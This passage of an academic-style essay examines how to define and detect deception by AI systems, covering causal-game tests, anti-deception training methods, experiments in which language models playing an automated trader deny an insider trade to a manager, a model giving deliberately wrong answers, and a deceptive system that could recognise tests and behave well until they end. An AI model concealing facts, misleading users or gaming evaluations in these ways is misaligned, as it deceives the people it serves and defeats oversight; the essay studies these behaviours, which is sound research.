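Sahbane and colleagues turned the definition into an algorithm that tests whether a policy is deceptive. For a given proposition, the algorithm checks, in every possible setting, whether the signaler intends the target's decision, whether each agent believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. The policy is deceptive if all three clauses hold in any setting. Checking every setting is easy in the war game, where the signaler is either strong or weak, and in the betting game, which has only six combinations of answer and incentive. But someone has to choose the proposition, and a policy that passes the test for one proposition might still deceive the target about another.

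They then compared two ways to train a signaler not to deceive. The first, *path-specific objectives*, removes the arrow from the signaler's decision to the target's decision during training, so that the signaler cannot learn to influence the target. In the war game, the signaler is then rewarded only for doing what suits its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. In the betting game, the signaler can affect its payoff only through the target's bet, so without the arrow every policy is equally good and it learns nothing. The method prevents deception by preventing all influence, including teaching and honest persuasion.

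The other method, *shielding*, starts with a policy that researchers know to be safe. Whenever training produces a better policy, the algorithm checks it for deception and adopts it only if it passes. The algorithm then compares later candidates with the adopted policy. Shielding allows the signaler to influence the target honestly.

| Training method | War game | Betting game |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | Deceptive, with the highest payoff | Deceptive, with the highest payoff |
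| Path-specific objectives | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learned nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

Sahbane and colleagues presented these 2023 experiments as a proof of concept. Each game has a single round, the target's policy never changes, and anyone could find the best policies without training. The exhaustive check would quickly become impractical in larger games. Shielding also needs a safe policy to start from, and Sahbane and colleagues did not know whether it would reliably find good safe policies in general.

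### From toy games to language models

Later work has tried to apply the guarantee test to systems whose goals and internal models researchers do not know. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioral version, in which an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome makes it change its policy. They prove that this version matches the one based on the agent's beliefs and utilities if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and breaks ties in favor of the alternative policy.

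Researchers applied this definition of intention to agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had always found the coin at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the end, so it had not been running there to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in many different places changed course, so by this test it intended to get the coin.

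Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old. They told it to make a user say "banana", and when the user asked for breakfast ideas, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It did not hint if the user had already mentioned a banana, but it still did if the user had mentioned an apple. By the behavioral test, GPT-4 intended to make the user say "banana" but did not intend to make the user say "apple".

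The test gave a stranger result when a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive. GPT-4 translated them but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Since guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behavior, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. It would then be like a man who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him and accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be his uncle. The man did not intend to kill the pedestrian. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm relative to being helpful. In that case, they think, it may have intended to instruct the user.

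In either case, the added sentence guaranteed an outcome but also gave the model new information or changed its priorities. In the war game, we can fix the target's decision without changing anything else. With a language model, we usually guarantee an outcome by describing it in the prompt, which has the same drawbacks as testing the model's beliefs through the prompt.

Functional definitions avoid the problem by leaving out intention. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts that such definitions are useful, since deceptive behavior can do harm whatever its cause, but treats the cause as a separate question. A model may produce a falsehood because training made that continuation likely, or because it expects the falsehood to mislead someone. The guarantee test could in principle distinguish these cases. If the listener were certain to respond the same way without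 the falsehood, the model should lose its reason for producing it only in the second case.

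## Whether behavior can tell deception from error

The main objection to behavioral definitions is that they count mistakes and accidents as deception. Thormann makes this objection in the full draft of *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (the conference abstract names the author as Berger). In his example, it is Monday, but Mary's phone says it is Tuesday. She believes it and tells John they must hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John laughs at her for not knowing the days of the week. Mary hates it when he belittles her, so she shows him the phone, and he comes to believe it is Tuesday.

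Mary made a mistake, and few people would say she deceived John. But she moved him away from what he would have believed with better information, and his false belief served her goal of not being mocked. Her conduct therefore fits both Tarsney's definition of a deceptive statement and Dung's minimal condition for being capable of deception. Thormann acknowledges that neither philosopher offered his wording as a complete definition of deception.

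An accident can look even more like deception. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, a preprint from September 2026, independent researcher Yakov Shkolnikov describes a system that tosses one fair coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to admit this to the user. In a quarter of runs, it trades and does not admit it. The record of such a run looks like a cover-up, but the result of the second toss did not depend on the first, on the user's beliefs or on any gain. If the coins were biased so that the system traded with probability 0.9 and stayed silent with probability 0.9, 81 percent of runs would look like cover-ups, but the system would still be silent by chance and not because silence misleads the user.

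### Which definitions the objection affects

Mary's mistake and the coin tosses pose different problems for a definition of deception. Mary had a reason to convince John, but she also believed what she led him to believe. Coins have no beliefs, so they can't share the belief they produce in someone else, but they also have no reason to mislead.

Definitions that require a pattern to depend on the deceiver's payoff exclude the coins, which land the same way whatever the payoff. Park and colleagues' stricter wording requires the false belief to be a means to some outcome, and the adaptivity criterion in Chen and colleagues' survey requires a signal to become more likely as it becomes more useful. Requiring only regularity would not exclude the biased coins, because their pattern is very regular.

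But a sincere mistake can also be sensitive to payoffs. Thormann imagines a chatbot that has learned from internet forums the false claim that Unicode, the standard list of characters, includes a seahorse emoji. When a user asks for a source, the chatbot links to a forum post, which convinces her. Suppose training on user ratings has taught the chatbot to defend its answers with links, and it does so more often for users who reward this. The pattern is then systematic and useful to the chatbot, but it is only repeating what it has learned as a fact. A definition needs something like the traditional lack-of-belief clause to exclude this case.

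The causal definition has such a clause and an intention clause, so it should handle both problems. Mary would not have hurried to the seminar if she had seen that it was Monday, so under this definition she accepts that it is Tuesday and does not deceive John. Whether the chatbot counts as deceptive depends on what it would do if it observed that there was no seahorse emoji. If it would correct itself, it accepts its own answer. If it would still defend the answer, its belief is unidentifiable, and the definition could count it as a deceiver even though it has learned the falsehood as a fact.

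The intention clause should exclude the coin-flip system, but whether it does depends on how we apply it. Suppose the system gets a utility of 1 for keeping the profit from an insider trade and 0 otherwise, and its manager reverses the trade only if the system admits to it. Reporting by coin toss earns 0.25 on average, and always admitting earns 0. But if we fix the manager's responses as they are under the coin toss, always admitting also earns 0.25. That passes the guarantee test, so the system "intends" the manager to leave the trade alone. The other two clauses also hold, because she falsely accepts that there was no insider trade, and the system's report does not depend on whether there was one.

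Under a literal reading of the causal definition, the coins deceive her. But this reading assigns utilities to something that does not choose. We can avoid this by applying the test only to agents, which Kenton and colleagues define as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. We could also use the behavioral version of the test and check whether guaranteeing the outcome changes what the system does. Either way, we need to know how the system would behave in other circumstances, which we cannot learn from the record of a single run.

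### Secret numbers and unlikely answers

Shkolnikov names four errors that researchers can make when they infer a deceptive mechanism from deceptive-looking behavior. He tested for them on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. A language model scores each possible next word or piece of a word, and a separate step called sampling then picks one, usually at random but favoring high scores. Because both models' weights are public, he could read the scores before sampling.

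He calls the first error *deferred commitment*, which means treating a model's later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made that choice. In a guessing game, he showed the models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The text was identical in every run up to the question about which option they had chosen, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a secret choice that the others lacked. But the answers ranged across all ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9 percent of the probability.

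If a model never chose an option, then naming option 3 early in a game and option 7 later is neither a lie nor a change of mind. Shkolnikov found that such drift almost disappeared once the prompt contained a real choice, so the models were able to keep an existing choice secret.

*Selection misattribution* is the error of assuming that a model preferred whatever it ended up saying. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen a twenty-line equipment log and asked questions such as whether more than five entries recorded a warning. The sampling step discarded very unlikely answers, so a false answer was possible in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had scored the true answer higher. He then replaced the model's choice between "yes" and "no" with a random one, which was false about 53 percent of the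 time.

Shkolnikov concludes that the ranking of the scores, and not the sampled answer, indicates potential deceit. That seems too strong, because we also need to know why the model assigns those probabilities. A poker player might bluff at random on one weak hand in five because that rate works against her opponents. She is still trying to deceive them, even though she is more likely to play any given weak hand honestly. Similarly, a model could give a falsehood a probability of only 0.2 and be deceptive, if training had raised that probability from zero because the falsehood misled people.

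### The trader and the tip

*Utility misattribution* is the error of calling a model's preference for a falsehood deceit without showing that the model prefers it partly because misleading someone is advantageous. The model might instead be bad at the question. Shkolnikov suggests comparing a trader who falsely denies an insider trade with one who confesses to a trade it never made. Only the denial protects gains, so a model that favors both falsehoods equally is probably inaccurate rather than deceptive.

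His main experiments adapt a scenario that Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn devised in 2023. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader. A colleague tells Alpha in confidence about a coming merger, Alpha buys the shares, and a manager called Amy asks whether it knew beforehand. Shkolnikov measured the model's preference for concealment as

*P*(deny) / ( *P*(deny) + *P*(admit) ),

so a model that gives denial a probability of 0.3 and admission 0.1 has a concealment preference of 0.75.

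In prompts where Amy knew nothing about the source of the trade, the concealment preference averaged 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen than in prompts where she already knew. The difference depended heavily on the question's wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the honest answer was "yes", but only 8 points and 1 point when the honest answer was "no", as in "Was the merger unknown to you until it was announced publicly?"

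The comparison resembles the guarantee test. If Amy already knows, a denial cannot keep her from finding out, so a model that was concealing the tip for that purpose has less reason to conceal it. But the sentence about what Amy knows also repeats that Alpha heard about the merger before it was public, which might make the model more likely to answer "yes" regardless of what Amy knows. Shkolnikov ran a follow-up with different descriptions of her knowledge, but the first version failed its own checks, and the revised version did not establish that the model was responding to a possible change in her beliefs.

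He also told some models that Alpha's objective was to maximize quarterly returns. When the honest answer was "yes" and concealment protected the gains, this raised the preference for concealment by 12 points for Gemma and 9 for Qwen. When concealment would forfeit the gains, a trader pursuing returns should confess, but the instruction still raised the preference for concealment by 3 and 4 points. Shkolnikov infers that the instruction did not work by giving the model that objective. The effect was much smaller when concealment forfeited the gains, though, so the payoff may have had some influence. The models failed checks of whether they understood the payoffs, and he treats the comparison as exploratory.

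The fourth error, *emergence misattribution*, is to assume that a model developed a deceptive strategy by itself when the strategy could have come from its prompt or training. One prompt gave Alpha the objective of protecting its gains and said it would lose them if it named a non-public source. Another added the tactic of presenting the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding the tactic raised the concealment preference by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models reasoned first, and Shkolnikov cut off their reasoning before it gave away the answer, the gaps between the two prompts were about 36 and 29 points. He had preregistered the other experiments, publicly fixing his hypotheses and analysis in advance, but not this one.

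Where a strategy comes from matters less for deciding whether a model deceives than for deciding whether it has goals of its own. Shkolnikov defines deceit as misrepresenting what the system knows, with intent both to mislead the recipient and to achieve an objective, and he allows someone else to supply the objective. For example, a salesman who knowingly misleads customers on his manager's orders is still deceiving them.

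### Strategic deception and generalized beliefs

Shkolnikov's experiments look for deception in how a model's preferences change with circumstances. Thormann instead puts the deceiver's beliefs and desires back into the definition, in a form that he hopes will be less controversial to attribute to machines. He calls these states *g-beliefs* and *g-desires*, and he identifies them by their role in guiding behavior. A state is a g-belief that *p*, and another is a g-desire that *q*, if they meet two conditions:

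1. Their joint function is to produce behavior that, when *p* is true, tends to make *q* true as well.
2. They can be combined flexibly. Replacing either one with a sufficiently different g-belief or g-desire, while keeping the other, gives a combination that functions to cause different behavior.

"Function" here has Artiga and Paternotte's sense, so the states must exist because they had this effect in design, training or some other selection process. A g-belief can therefore be false and keep its function, just as a diseased heart still has the function of pumping blood.

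The second condition excludes very simple things. A table's four legs help people sit at it, but the table could not behave differently if its goal were to make people leave. An alarm call that always triggers flight also fails, because it combines the news of a predator and the instruction to flee in a single signal. A thermostat barely qualifies. Its measured and target temperatures can vary separately, and their combination determines whether the heating turns on or off.

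Under Thormann's definition, an entity *E* strategically deceives another agent *A* if and only if:

1. *E*'s behavior causes *A* to g-believe a false proposition *p*, or prevents *A* from coming to g-believe that *p* is false;
2. *E* g-believes that *p* is false; and
3. the behavior results from *E*'s g-beliefs and g-desires in the way that they function to cause behavior, so that:
   - (a) *E* g-desires that *A* g-believe *p*, or that *A* not g-believe that *p* is false; and
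   - (b) *E* g-believes that this behavior makes *A* g-believe *p*.

A footnote in both the paper and Berger's abstract allows ordinary beliefs when the target is human. In Laura Mack's case, the first clause would therefore require a false belief, as the traditional definition does.

As expected, the definition does not count errors as deception. Mary g-believes that it is Tuesday, and the chatbot g-believes that the emoji exists, so neither meets the second clause. The coins have no g-beliefs. The second clause also excludes the system in the nuclear command center that withholds a report it has not read, because it has no g-belief about whether an attack is coming. Strategic deception is therefore narrower than both the causal definition and the traditional definition as amended to cover Michael and the bridge.

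The third clause requires *E* to have g-beliefs about what *A* g-believes. A thermostat therefore cannot deceive anyone, and an opossum that plays dead by reflex does not do so strategically. Whether a language model can deceive is an empirical question. Thormann cites work by Yang and colleagues (2024), who told models either to answer honestly or to lie. When the models were told to lie, true statements produced the activity in their final layers that false statements would otherwise have produced, and vice versa. Replacing this activity with activity from the honest condition made the answers honest. He also cites Zhu and colleagues, who used a model's internal activity to determine what a character in a story believed.

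Thormann admits that these results do not yet show that any model meets his definition. Showing this would require evidence that a model represents the effect of its *own* answer on the listener, and that this representation helps to produce the answer. He proposes looking for such a representation at the end of a deceptive answer, then disrupting it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

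### The trouble with attributing beliefs to language models

To apply Thormann's second clause, we have to find out what a model takes to be true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind explain in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) why this is harder with a language model than with a person or an animal.

One reason is that a model's apparent beliefs depend heavily on its prompt. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise. But when they gave Gemini a far-fetched role, such as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen had no such lasting effect either. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen had probably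 changed what it believed about itself. If so, Gemini was honestly mistaken when it said it was Qwen, and a researcher who assumed its beliefs hadn't changed would have wrongly called the statement a lie.

Deception is also hard to tell from error because we usually infer what someone believes from what she does and what she wants. This works with animals because we have a fair idea of what they want, such as food or safety. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so several combinations can fit the same behavior. In one test, a user claimed to be making a biological weapon, asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, and demanded a one-letter answer. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then volunteered that it had done so to obstruct the user. Smith and colleagues think it was probably trying to refuse within the one-letter limit, but it might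 also have been trying to deceive the user and failed to hide it.

A person's actions often reveal that she does not believe what she says, as when she insists that a bridge is safe but refuses to cross it. A model that only converses takes no actions that we could compare with its statements, and if it contradicts itself, we may not know which statement to believe. Smith and colleagues suggest that models that use tools and take actions may provide clearer evidence.

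They still consider talk of model beliefs meaningful. Like Dennett, they take an *interpretational* view, on which a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. They prefer this to requiring an internal representation, partly because it is more permissive, though they grant that an explicit representation might be enough for belief. Their view also allows some beliefs to have no precise content. In their example, if you say you left your keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether you believe it is on the bed or in a coat pocket.

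If a system's beliefs consist in how it would behave across many situations, then its behavior in enough of those situations is evidence of what it believes. This brings behavioral definitions closer to definitions that mention the deceiver's beliefs. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as though it needs to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is clearly skeptical, that suggests a habit rather than an attempt to change what the owner thinks.

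Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute are more cautious about describing AI in mental terms. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers then were impressed by anecdotes, such as one about the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. When Herbert Terrace recorded and counted the signs of another chimpanzee, Nim, he found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting Nim.

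Summerfield and colleagues hold that deception requires an agent to mislead another with false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. Researchers should be careful with mental terms when they cannot show both, and should first rule out chance and error. For example, one study of models playing chess against a strong program counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the program, although a model might simply have played badly.

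They give the example of a tennis player who calls a ball out when it was in. To know whether she is cheating, we have to find out whether she does it repeatedly. Repetition is some evidence of cheating, but a short-sighted player might also make the same wrong call all afternoon. It would be stronger evidence if she made the wrong call mostly on her opponent's shots, and mostly on important points. Such a comparison can provide good evidence of cheating without any examination of the player's brain. Shkolnikov proposes the same kind of comparison between false denials and false confessions.

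### Managing the risk

A defender of behavioral definitions can accept much of this and still argue that the effect on people matters more than the mechanism when the goal is to manage risk. Park and colleagues group very different mechanisms together for this reason, and Chen and colleagues define AI deception by the effect of a system's signals on the receiver. Shkolnikov accepts this use of a broad definition and notes that even old poker programs harmed gamblers.

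Starace and colleagues take a similar approach to regulating research. They propose four levels of precaution for work on deceptive algorithms, modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. A project's level depends on factors including how much harm the algorithm could do, how reversible the harm would be and how many people it could affect. The researcher's good intentions do not lower the level. The same reasoning applies to the intentions of AI systems, since a virus can be dangerous without intending anything.

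The reply is convincing about harm. If Laura Mack's account is right, she was just as badly misled whether Olivia granted the extension by mistake or as part of a strategy. Anyone deciding whether to compensate her, or whether to let such a system answer tenants' emails, can largely ignore the difference. But high stakes do not make a system more likely to be scheming, and Summerfield and colleagues warn against accepting weaker evidence because the danger would be serious.

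The mechanism matters more for predicting what a system will do next and for deciding how to fix it. Thormann agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever is going on inside it, but he argues that strategic deception is a better sign of that danger. A system that tracks what its listener believes can adjust its story to that listener, while one that only repeats errors or reflexes will probably mislead fewer people when circumstances change. This argument may underestimate the danger of simple systems, because millions of people can believe the same falsehood without it being tailored to them, and a chatbot can flatter all its users without understanding any of them.

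Smith and colleagues give a better reason to care about the mechanism. Developers can measure flattery by examining a model's answers, and can reduce it through training without first deciding whether it is deceptive. A system that deceives strategically might recognize the test and behave well until it is over. Its developers might then find no misleading behavior to correct, however they varied the questions, unless they also kept the system from recognizing the test.

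## Whether the definitions are neutral about the deceived party's mind

The cases of Mary's phone, the coin-flip system and the chatbot with its seahorse emoji all raise doubts about the party that misleads, but nobody in those debates doubts that John came to believe it was Tuesday. An eliminativist would doubt it, because eliminativists think nobody has beliefs.

A definition of deception can be neutral in three ways about whether the deceived party has beliefs. It is neutral *in application* if we can tell whether a case meets it without first settling whether people have beliefs. It is neutral *in its verdicts* if the same cases count as deception whether its clause about the target refers to beliefs or to whatever stands in for them. It is neutral *in its rationale* if the reason for forbidding what it covers would still hold after we discovered that there are no beliefs.

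A definition can be neutral about the deceived party's mind in how it is applied but not in why it was adopted. Suppose a city bans landlords from sending tenants unlabeled AI-written emails. An inspector can apply the rule by checking whether an AI system wrote each email and whether it was labeled, whatever she thinks about belief. But if the city adopted the rule because unlabeled emails give tenants false beliefs, its rationale is not neutral.

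A definition that is not neutral in application cannot be used until philosophers agree about belief, which they may never do. But neutrality is not enough to make a definition adequate, since a definition that counted every email of more than 200 words as deceptive would also be neutral.

### The case against belief

Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that our everyday talk of beliefs and desires is a theory, which philosophers call *folk psychology*. This theory has laws, although we rarely state them. For example, someone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true, and someone who believes both *p* and *if p then q* will also believe *q*, unless she is confused or distracted.

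Like any theory, folk psychology could be wrong, and Churchland thinks it has a poor record. It explains almost nothing about sleep, mental illness, memory or how a fielder catches a ball on the run. It treats learning as storing and handling beliefs, but a baby must first learn how to do that. It has hardly improved since Sophocles, and people have stopped applying it to the wind and the sea, which they once thought could be angry. It also doesn't connect with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience fit together into a single account of human beings, which so far has no place for beliefs. He concludes only that folk psychology is a serious candidate for elimination.

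Churchland imagines a future neuroscience that describes a person's state as a four- or five-dimensional solid. A sentence the person confidently asserts would be a one-dimensional projection of that solid, like a shadow on a wall. If she is right, when Laura Mack told a news station that she had thought the emails came from someone in the office, her words would have carried real information about her state but would not have reported a belief, because states of the kind folk psychology describes would not exist.

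A functionalist might reply that a belief is whatever plays the right role, so it doesn't matter if nothing in the brain looks like one. Churchland answers that alchemists could have defended their theory the same way. They explained why metals shine and melt by saying that metals contained a spirit called mercury. When atomic chemistry arrived, an alchemist could have said that being "ensouled by mercury" only *means* being disposed to reflect light, to liquefy when heated, and so on. This would have protected alchemy from refutation, but the same move could protect any bad theory.

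Stephen Stich gave a different argument in *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983). We classify beliefs by their content, or what they are about. Stich argued that this classification is vague, depends on how much the believer resembles the person describing her, and fails for very young children and people with mental illness. He thought scientific psychology should classify mental states by the properties that give them their effects.

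But this argument does not show that there are no beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a category can be unsuitable for science and still have members. "Weed" is a poor category for botany, yet there are weeds. If beliefs are like weeds, a rule against causing false beliefs makes as much sense as a city ordinance against letting weeds grow.

Stich later made a stronger argument with Ramsey and Garon. They claimed that people ordinarily think of beliefs as "functionally discrete, semantically interpretable states" that help to cause behavior. When Inspector Clouseau infers that the butler did it, we can therefore ask which of his beliefs led him to that conclusion. But some artificial neural networks store everything they have learned across the same connections, so no part of the network is the record of any one fact. They argued that if human memory works this way,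 people have no beliefs. Some critics reply that careful analysis of such a network can still find the information responsible for an output. Others, including Dennett, reply that the ordinary concept of belief never required a separate record of each belief.

### Realist replies and Stich's later doubt

Horgan and Woodward (1985), in *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, answer Churchland point by point. They think it is a mistake to decide in advance what a theory should explain. People once held optics back by demanding that its theories explain facts about vision that turned out to belong to physiology and psychology. Horgan and Woodward also doubt that folk psychology has stood still, since people now appeal more readily to unconscious motives and to the situation someone is in. Even if it had stood still, they argue, that would not make it false, since the judgment that a rock broke a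 pot rests on ideas that have barely changed in a thousand years and nobody thinks it is false for that reason.

Their most important reply concerns the missing connection with neuroscience. The philosopher Donald Davidson held that every particular mental event is a brain event, although no laws connect *kinds* of mental event with *kinds* of brain event. If he was right, Mack's belief about her deadline could be an event in her brain even if neuroscience never has a category for believing that one has until November 30.

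This reply shows that Churchland's conclusion doesn't follow from the failure to reduce folk psychology to neuroscience, but it doesn't show that people have beliefs. Realists mostly defend that claim by appealing to the success of folk psychology. We predict what people will do by attributing beliefs to them, and the best explanation of why this works may be that they have those beliefs. Eliminativists respond that phlogiston and vital spirit also seemed to explain a great deal until better theories replaced them.

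Other critics say eliminativism refutes itself, because anyone who asserts there are no beliefs must believe it. Churchland compares this to a seventeenth-century argument that nobody can deny the existence of vital spirit, since a person without it would be dead and unable to deny anything. Both arguments use the disputed theory as a premise.

Stich later came to doubt that the question of whether beliefs exist has a determinate answer. If there are no beliefs, the word "belief" refers to nothing, as "demon" does. But people can refer to something they are wrong about, and Stich found no principled rule for how wrong a theory must be before its terms refer to nothing. He had already reached a similar conclusion about animals in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (Stich, 1979), which argues that the question is moot and that more information about animals would not settle it, because the difficulty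 is whether our concept of belief can properly apply to them.

One answer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that we don't need a theory of reference to know that there are no demons. We also lack agreed rules for distinguishing persons from non-persons, but we still keep the distinction. These examples show that some cases are clear, but human belief may not be one of them. If neuroscience turned out to resemble folk psychology only in some respects, Stich's doubt would be reasonable. We could then never use a definition that required us to settle first whether people have beliefs.

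### What Fodor, Lewis and Dennett would look for

Realists also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Suppose the target in the war game is a small program with two rules. If a scout reports the signaler's type, the program attacks a weak signaler and leaves a strong one alone. Without a report, it attacks only if the signaler retreats. So when a weak signaler defends and no scout reports its type, the program leaves it alone.

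The program accepts that the signaler is strong, since it acts as it would if it received a report that the signaler is strong, and it would have attacked if the report had said weak. This behavior does not settle whether the program *believes* that the signaler is strong.

Jerry Fodor would look inside the program to decide whether it has a belief. On his view, as *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* explains it, believing something means standing in a certain computational relation to an internal sentence with that meaning. The program has no internal sentence meaning that the signaler is strong, because it goes straight from "defends" to leaving the signaler alone. A second program might write "the signaler is strong" into its memory, then consult that entry to decide what to do. Fodor would have more reason to attribute a belief to the second program, although both behave the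 same way.

David Lewis would ask whether any state of the target comes close to filling the role that everyday psychology gives to belief. That role involves more than a single decision. If a general believed that the signaler was strong, the belief would combine with her other beliefs to produce new ones, and it might lead her to cancel an order for ladders or warn her allies. The program's state leads to only one action, so it probably falls short. Lewis would not require the general to have an internal sentence, as long as something in her filled the role.

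Dennett asks whether treating something as rational helps us predict what it will do. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) says we can settle this on practical grounds, without asking whether the object "really" has beliefs. We could predict the program by assuming that it wants to win and believes the signaler is strong, but reading its two rules would be just as easy. Assuming rationality is far more useful for predicting the general, because we can't read his brain.

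Suppose neuroscientists discover that human memory has no separate record for each fact. On Fodor's view, this would be strong evidence that people lack beliefs. On Lewis's view, whether people have beliefs would depend on whether the memory system as a whole could still fill the role of belief. Dennett would still say that people have beliefs, since they would be no harder to predict than before. He has remarked that refuting Fodor is a curious way to refute folk psychology. But Horgan and Woodward think he defends belief too weakly, because they read him as treating beliefs as useful fictions, and fictions cannot cause behavior.

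### How the definitions describe the target

The definitions of deception differ in how much of this dispute they bring in through their target clause:

- The traditional definition and those of Park, Shi, Tarsney and Dung require a false or less accurate belief, without saying what a belief is. So does the definition in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, which refers to causing "a false belief in another entity". Tarsney's credences and the belief scores of Abdulhai and colleagues also belong here, since a credence is a degree of belief.
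- The causal-game definition that Sahbane and Starace restate replaces belief with a response, namely acceptance.
- The biological definition that Kenton and colleagues adopted requires only that the target register a signal and react to it. Skyrms's definition also works without belief when its probabilities come from frequencies.

It is harder to say whether Thormann's g-beliefs are neutral about the target's mind, even if we ignore the footnote that allows ordinary beliefs in human targets. He requires that g-beliefs and g-desires can vary separately, as they do even in a thermostat. If everything a person has learned and wants is spread across the same connections, she may have no states that can vary separately. Much the same discovery that Ramsey, Stich and Garon thought would show that there are no beliefs could therefore stop his definition from applying to her.

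One option for an eliminativist, who holds that there are no beliefs, is to accept that "deception" means causing a false belief and conclude that nobody has ever been deceived. *AI Deception*, by Park and colleagues, defines deception this way and includes among its examples a bluff by Pluribus, a poker program that Meta and Carnegie Mellon University developed. Pluribus bet heavily without the best cards, and the other players folded. The eliminativist could accept the definition but deny that Pluribus deceived them, because they had no beliefs. Horgan and Woodward point out that the laws of folk psychology could also be vacuously true, if they say what beliefs would do and there are no beliefs. This position is consistent, but it implies that nothing could ever break a rule against deception.

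The eliminativist could instead adopt *mental fictionalism*, which the philosopher Adam Toon defends, and treat talk of belief as make-believe that helps us describe patterns of behavior. This is doubtful as an account of what people mean when they talk about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a defense attorney, who would sound absurd if she argued that her client could not have acted on the alleged beliefs because beliefs are not real. But an eliminativist can recommend make-believe without claiming that people already engage in it.

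Even so, applying the definition to Pluribus would require saying which pattern counts as a false belief about its cards. The natural proposal is that the players folded as they would have if they had seen that Pluribus held a strong hand, and would have stayed in if they had seen its actual hand. An eliminativist who makes this proposal has replaced an unexplained notion of belief with acceptance.

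### The argument from shared dispositions

Here is the argument that acceptance makes a definition neutral in application:

1. The target clause mentions only what the target does, what she would do on observing that a proposition is true or false, and whether it is in fact false.
2. Realists and eliminativists can agree about all of this, because they disagree about what explains behavior and not about the behavior itself.
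3. They can therefore agree about whether the clause is met.

In the war game, for example, both sides can agree on what the target does when a weak signaler defends and what it would do if it saw the signaler's type. Acceptance depends only on these two behaviors. The argument also applies to the clause about the deceiver's lack of belief, because the causal definition uses acceptance there too.

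Horgan and Woodward unintentionally lend some support to this argument. They accept that folk psychology would be false if a radical form of B. F. Skinner's behaviorism were correct. Skinner explained behavior by a creature's history of rewards, without attributing beliefs to it. If his theory were true, a target in the war game could still leave a defending signaler alone and attack one it had seen was weak. So even committed realists can describe a world in which people accept propositions without believing them.

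### Whether both sides agree about behavior

The second premise is easy to believe about what people actually do. It is less obvious about what they *would* have done, and acceptance always depends on what someone would have done. Suppose Mack did not phone the leasing office, and we want to know whether she would have phoned on learning that a machine wrote the emails. We would naturally reason that she wanted to keep her home, would have doubted the machine's authority and would have thought that phoning could settle the matter. This reasoning uses the laws of folk psychology. Churchland, who thinks those laws are radically false, himself says that we rely on them to justify claims about what someone would have done.

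He could still use them as rules of thumb. He grants that people predict one another remarkably well, and he thinks alchemists could do useful things with metals because of practical lore, not because their theory was right. But he also suspects that folk psychology succeeds partly because people apply it selectively and force their interpretations. If so, we should trust it least in a case like Mack's, which happened once and nobody can repeat.

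An experiment could avoid relying on folk psychology. Suppose researchers divide 300 similar tenants who owe rent into three equal groups and send them all the same offer of an extension. The first group gets an unlabeled email written by a machine. The second gets the same email, clearly labeled as machine-written. The third watches a leasing agent write and send the email. Ten tenants in the first group phone the office to check, compared with 60 in the second and 10 in the third.

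Sixty in every 100 tenants would phone after reading the label that says a machine wrote the email. Between 10 and 20 would phone after the unlabeled email or after watching the agent, depending on how far those two groups overlap. If all of them would also phone after reading the label, then the remaining 40 to 50 would phone only on learning that a machine was the author, so they accept that a person wrote the unlabeled email. Realists and eliminativists can both do this calculation without having to say what is going on in a tenant's head.

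But the experiment doesn't show *which* tenants would have phoned, so it gives only a probability for someone like Mack. Her own statement that she thought the author was a person is better evidence. An eliminativist can use it too, since even on Churchland's view sincere statements carry information about the state that produces behavior. So the second premise seems right if we read it as a claim about which facts settle acceptance. The two sides may find those facts hard to discover and may trust different methods, but they don't need to settle whether beliefs exist.

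### Observing, and responding to a proposition

The word "observing" in the first premise is ambiguous. In a structural causal game, observing something requires only an information link, which doesn't imply any belief. For people, observing *that* something is the case usually involves coming to believe it. A tenant who looks at a label saying that a machine wrote the email, but doesn't take it in, has not observed that a machine wrote it. If we check whether she took it in by asking what she then believed, the definition is no longer neutral about her mind.

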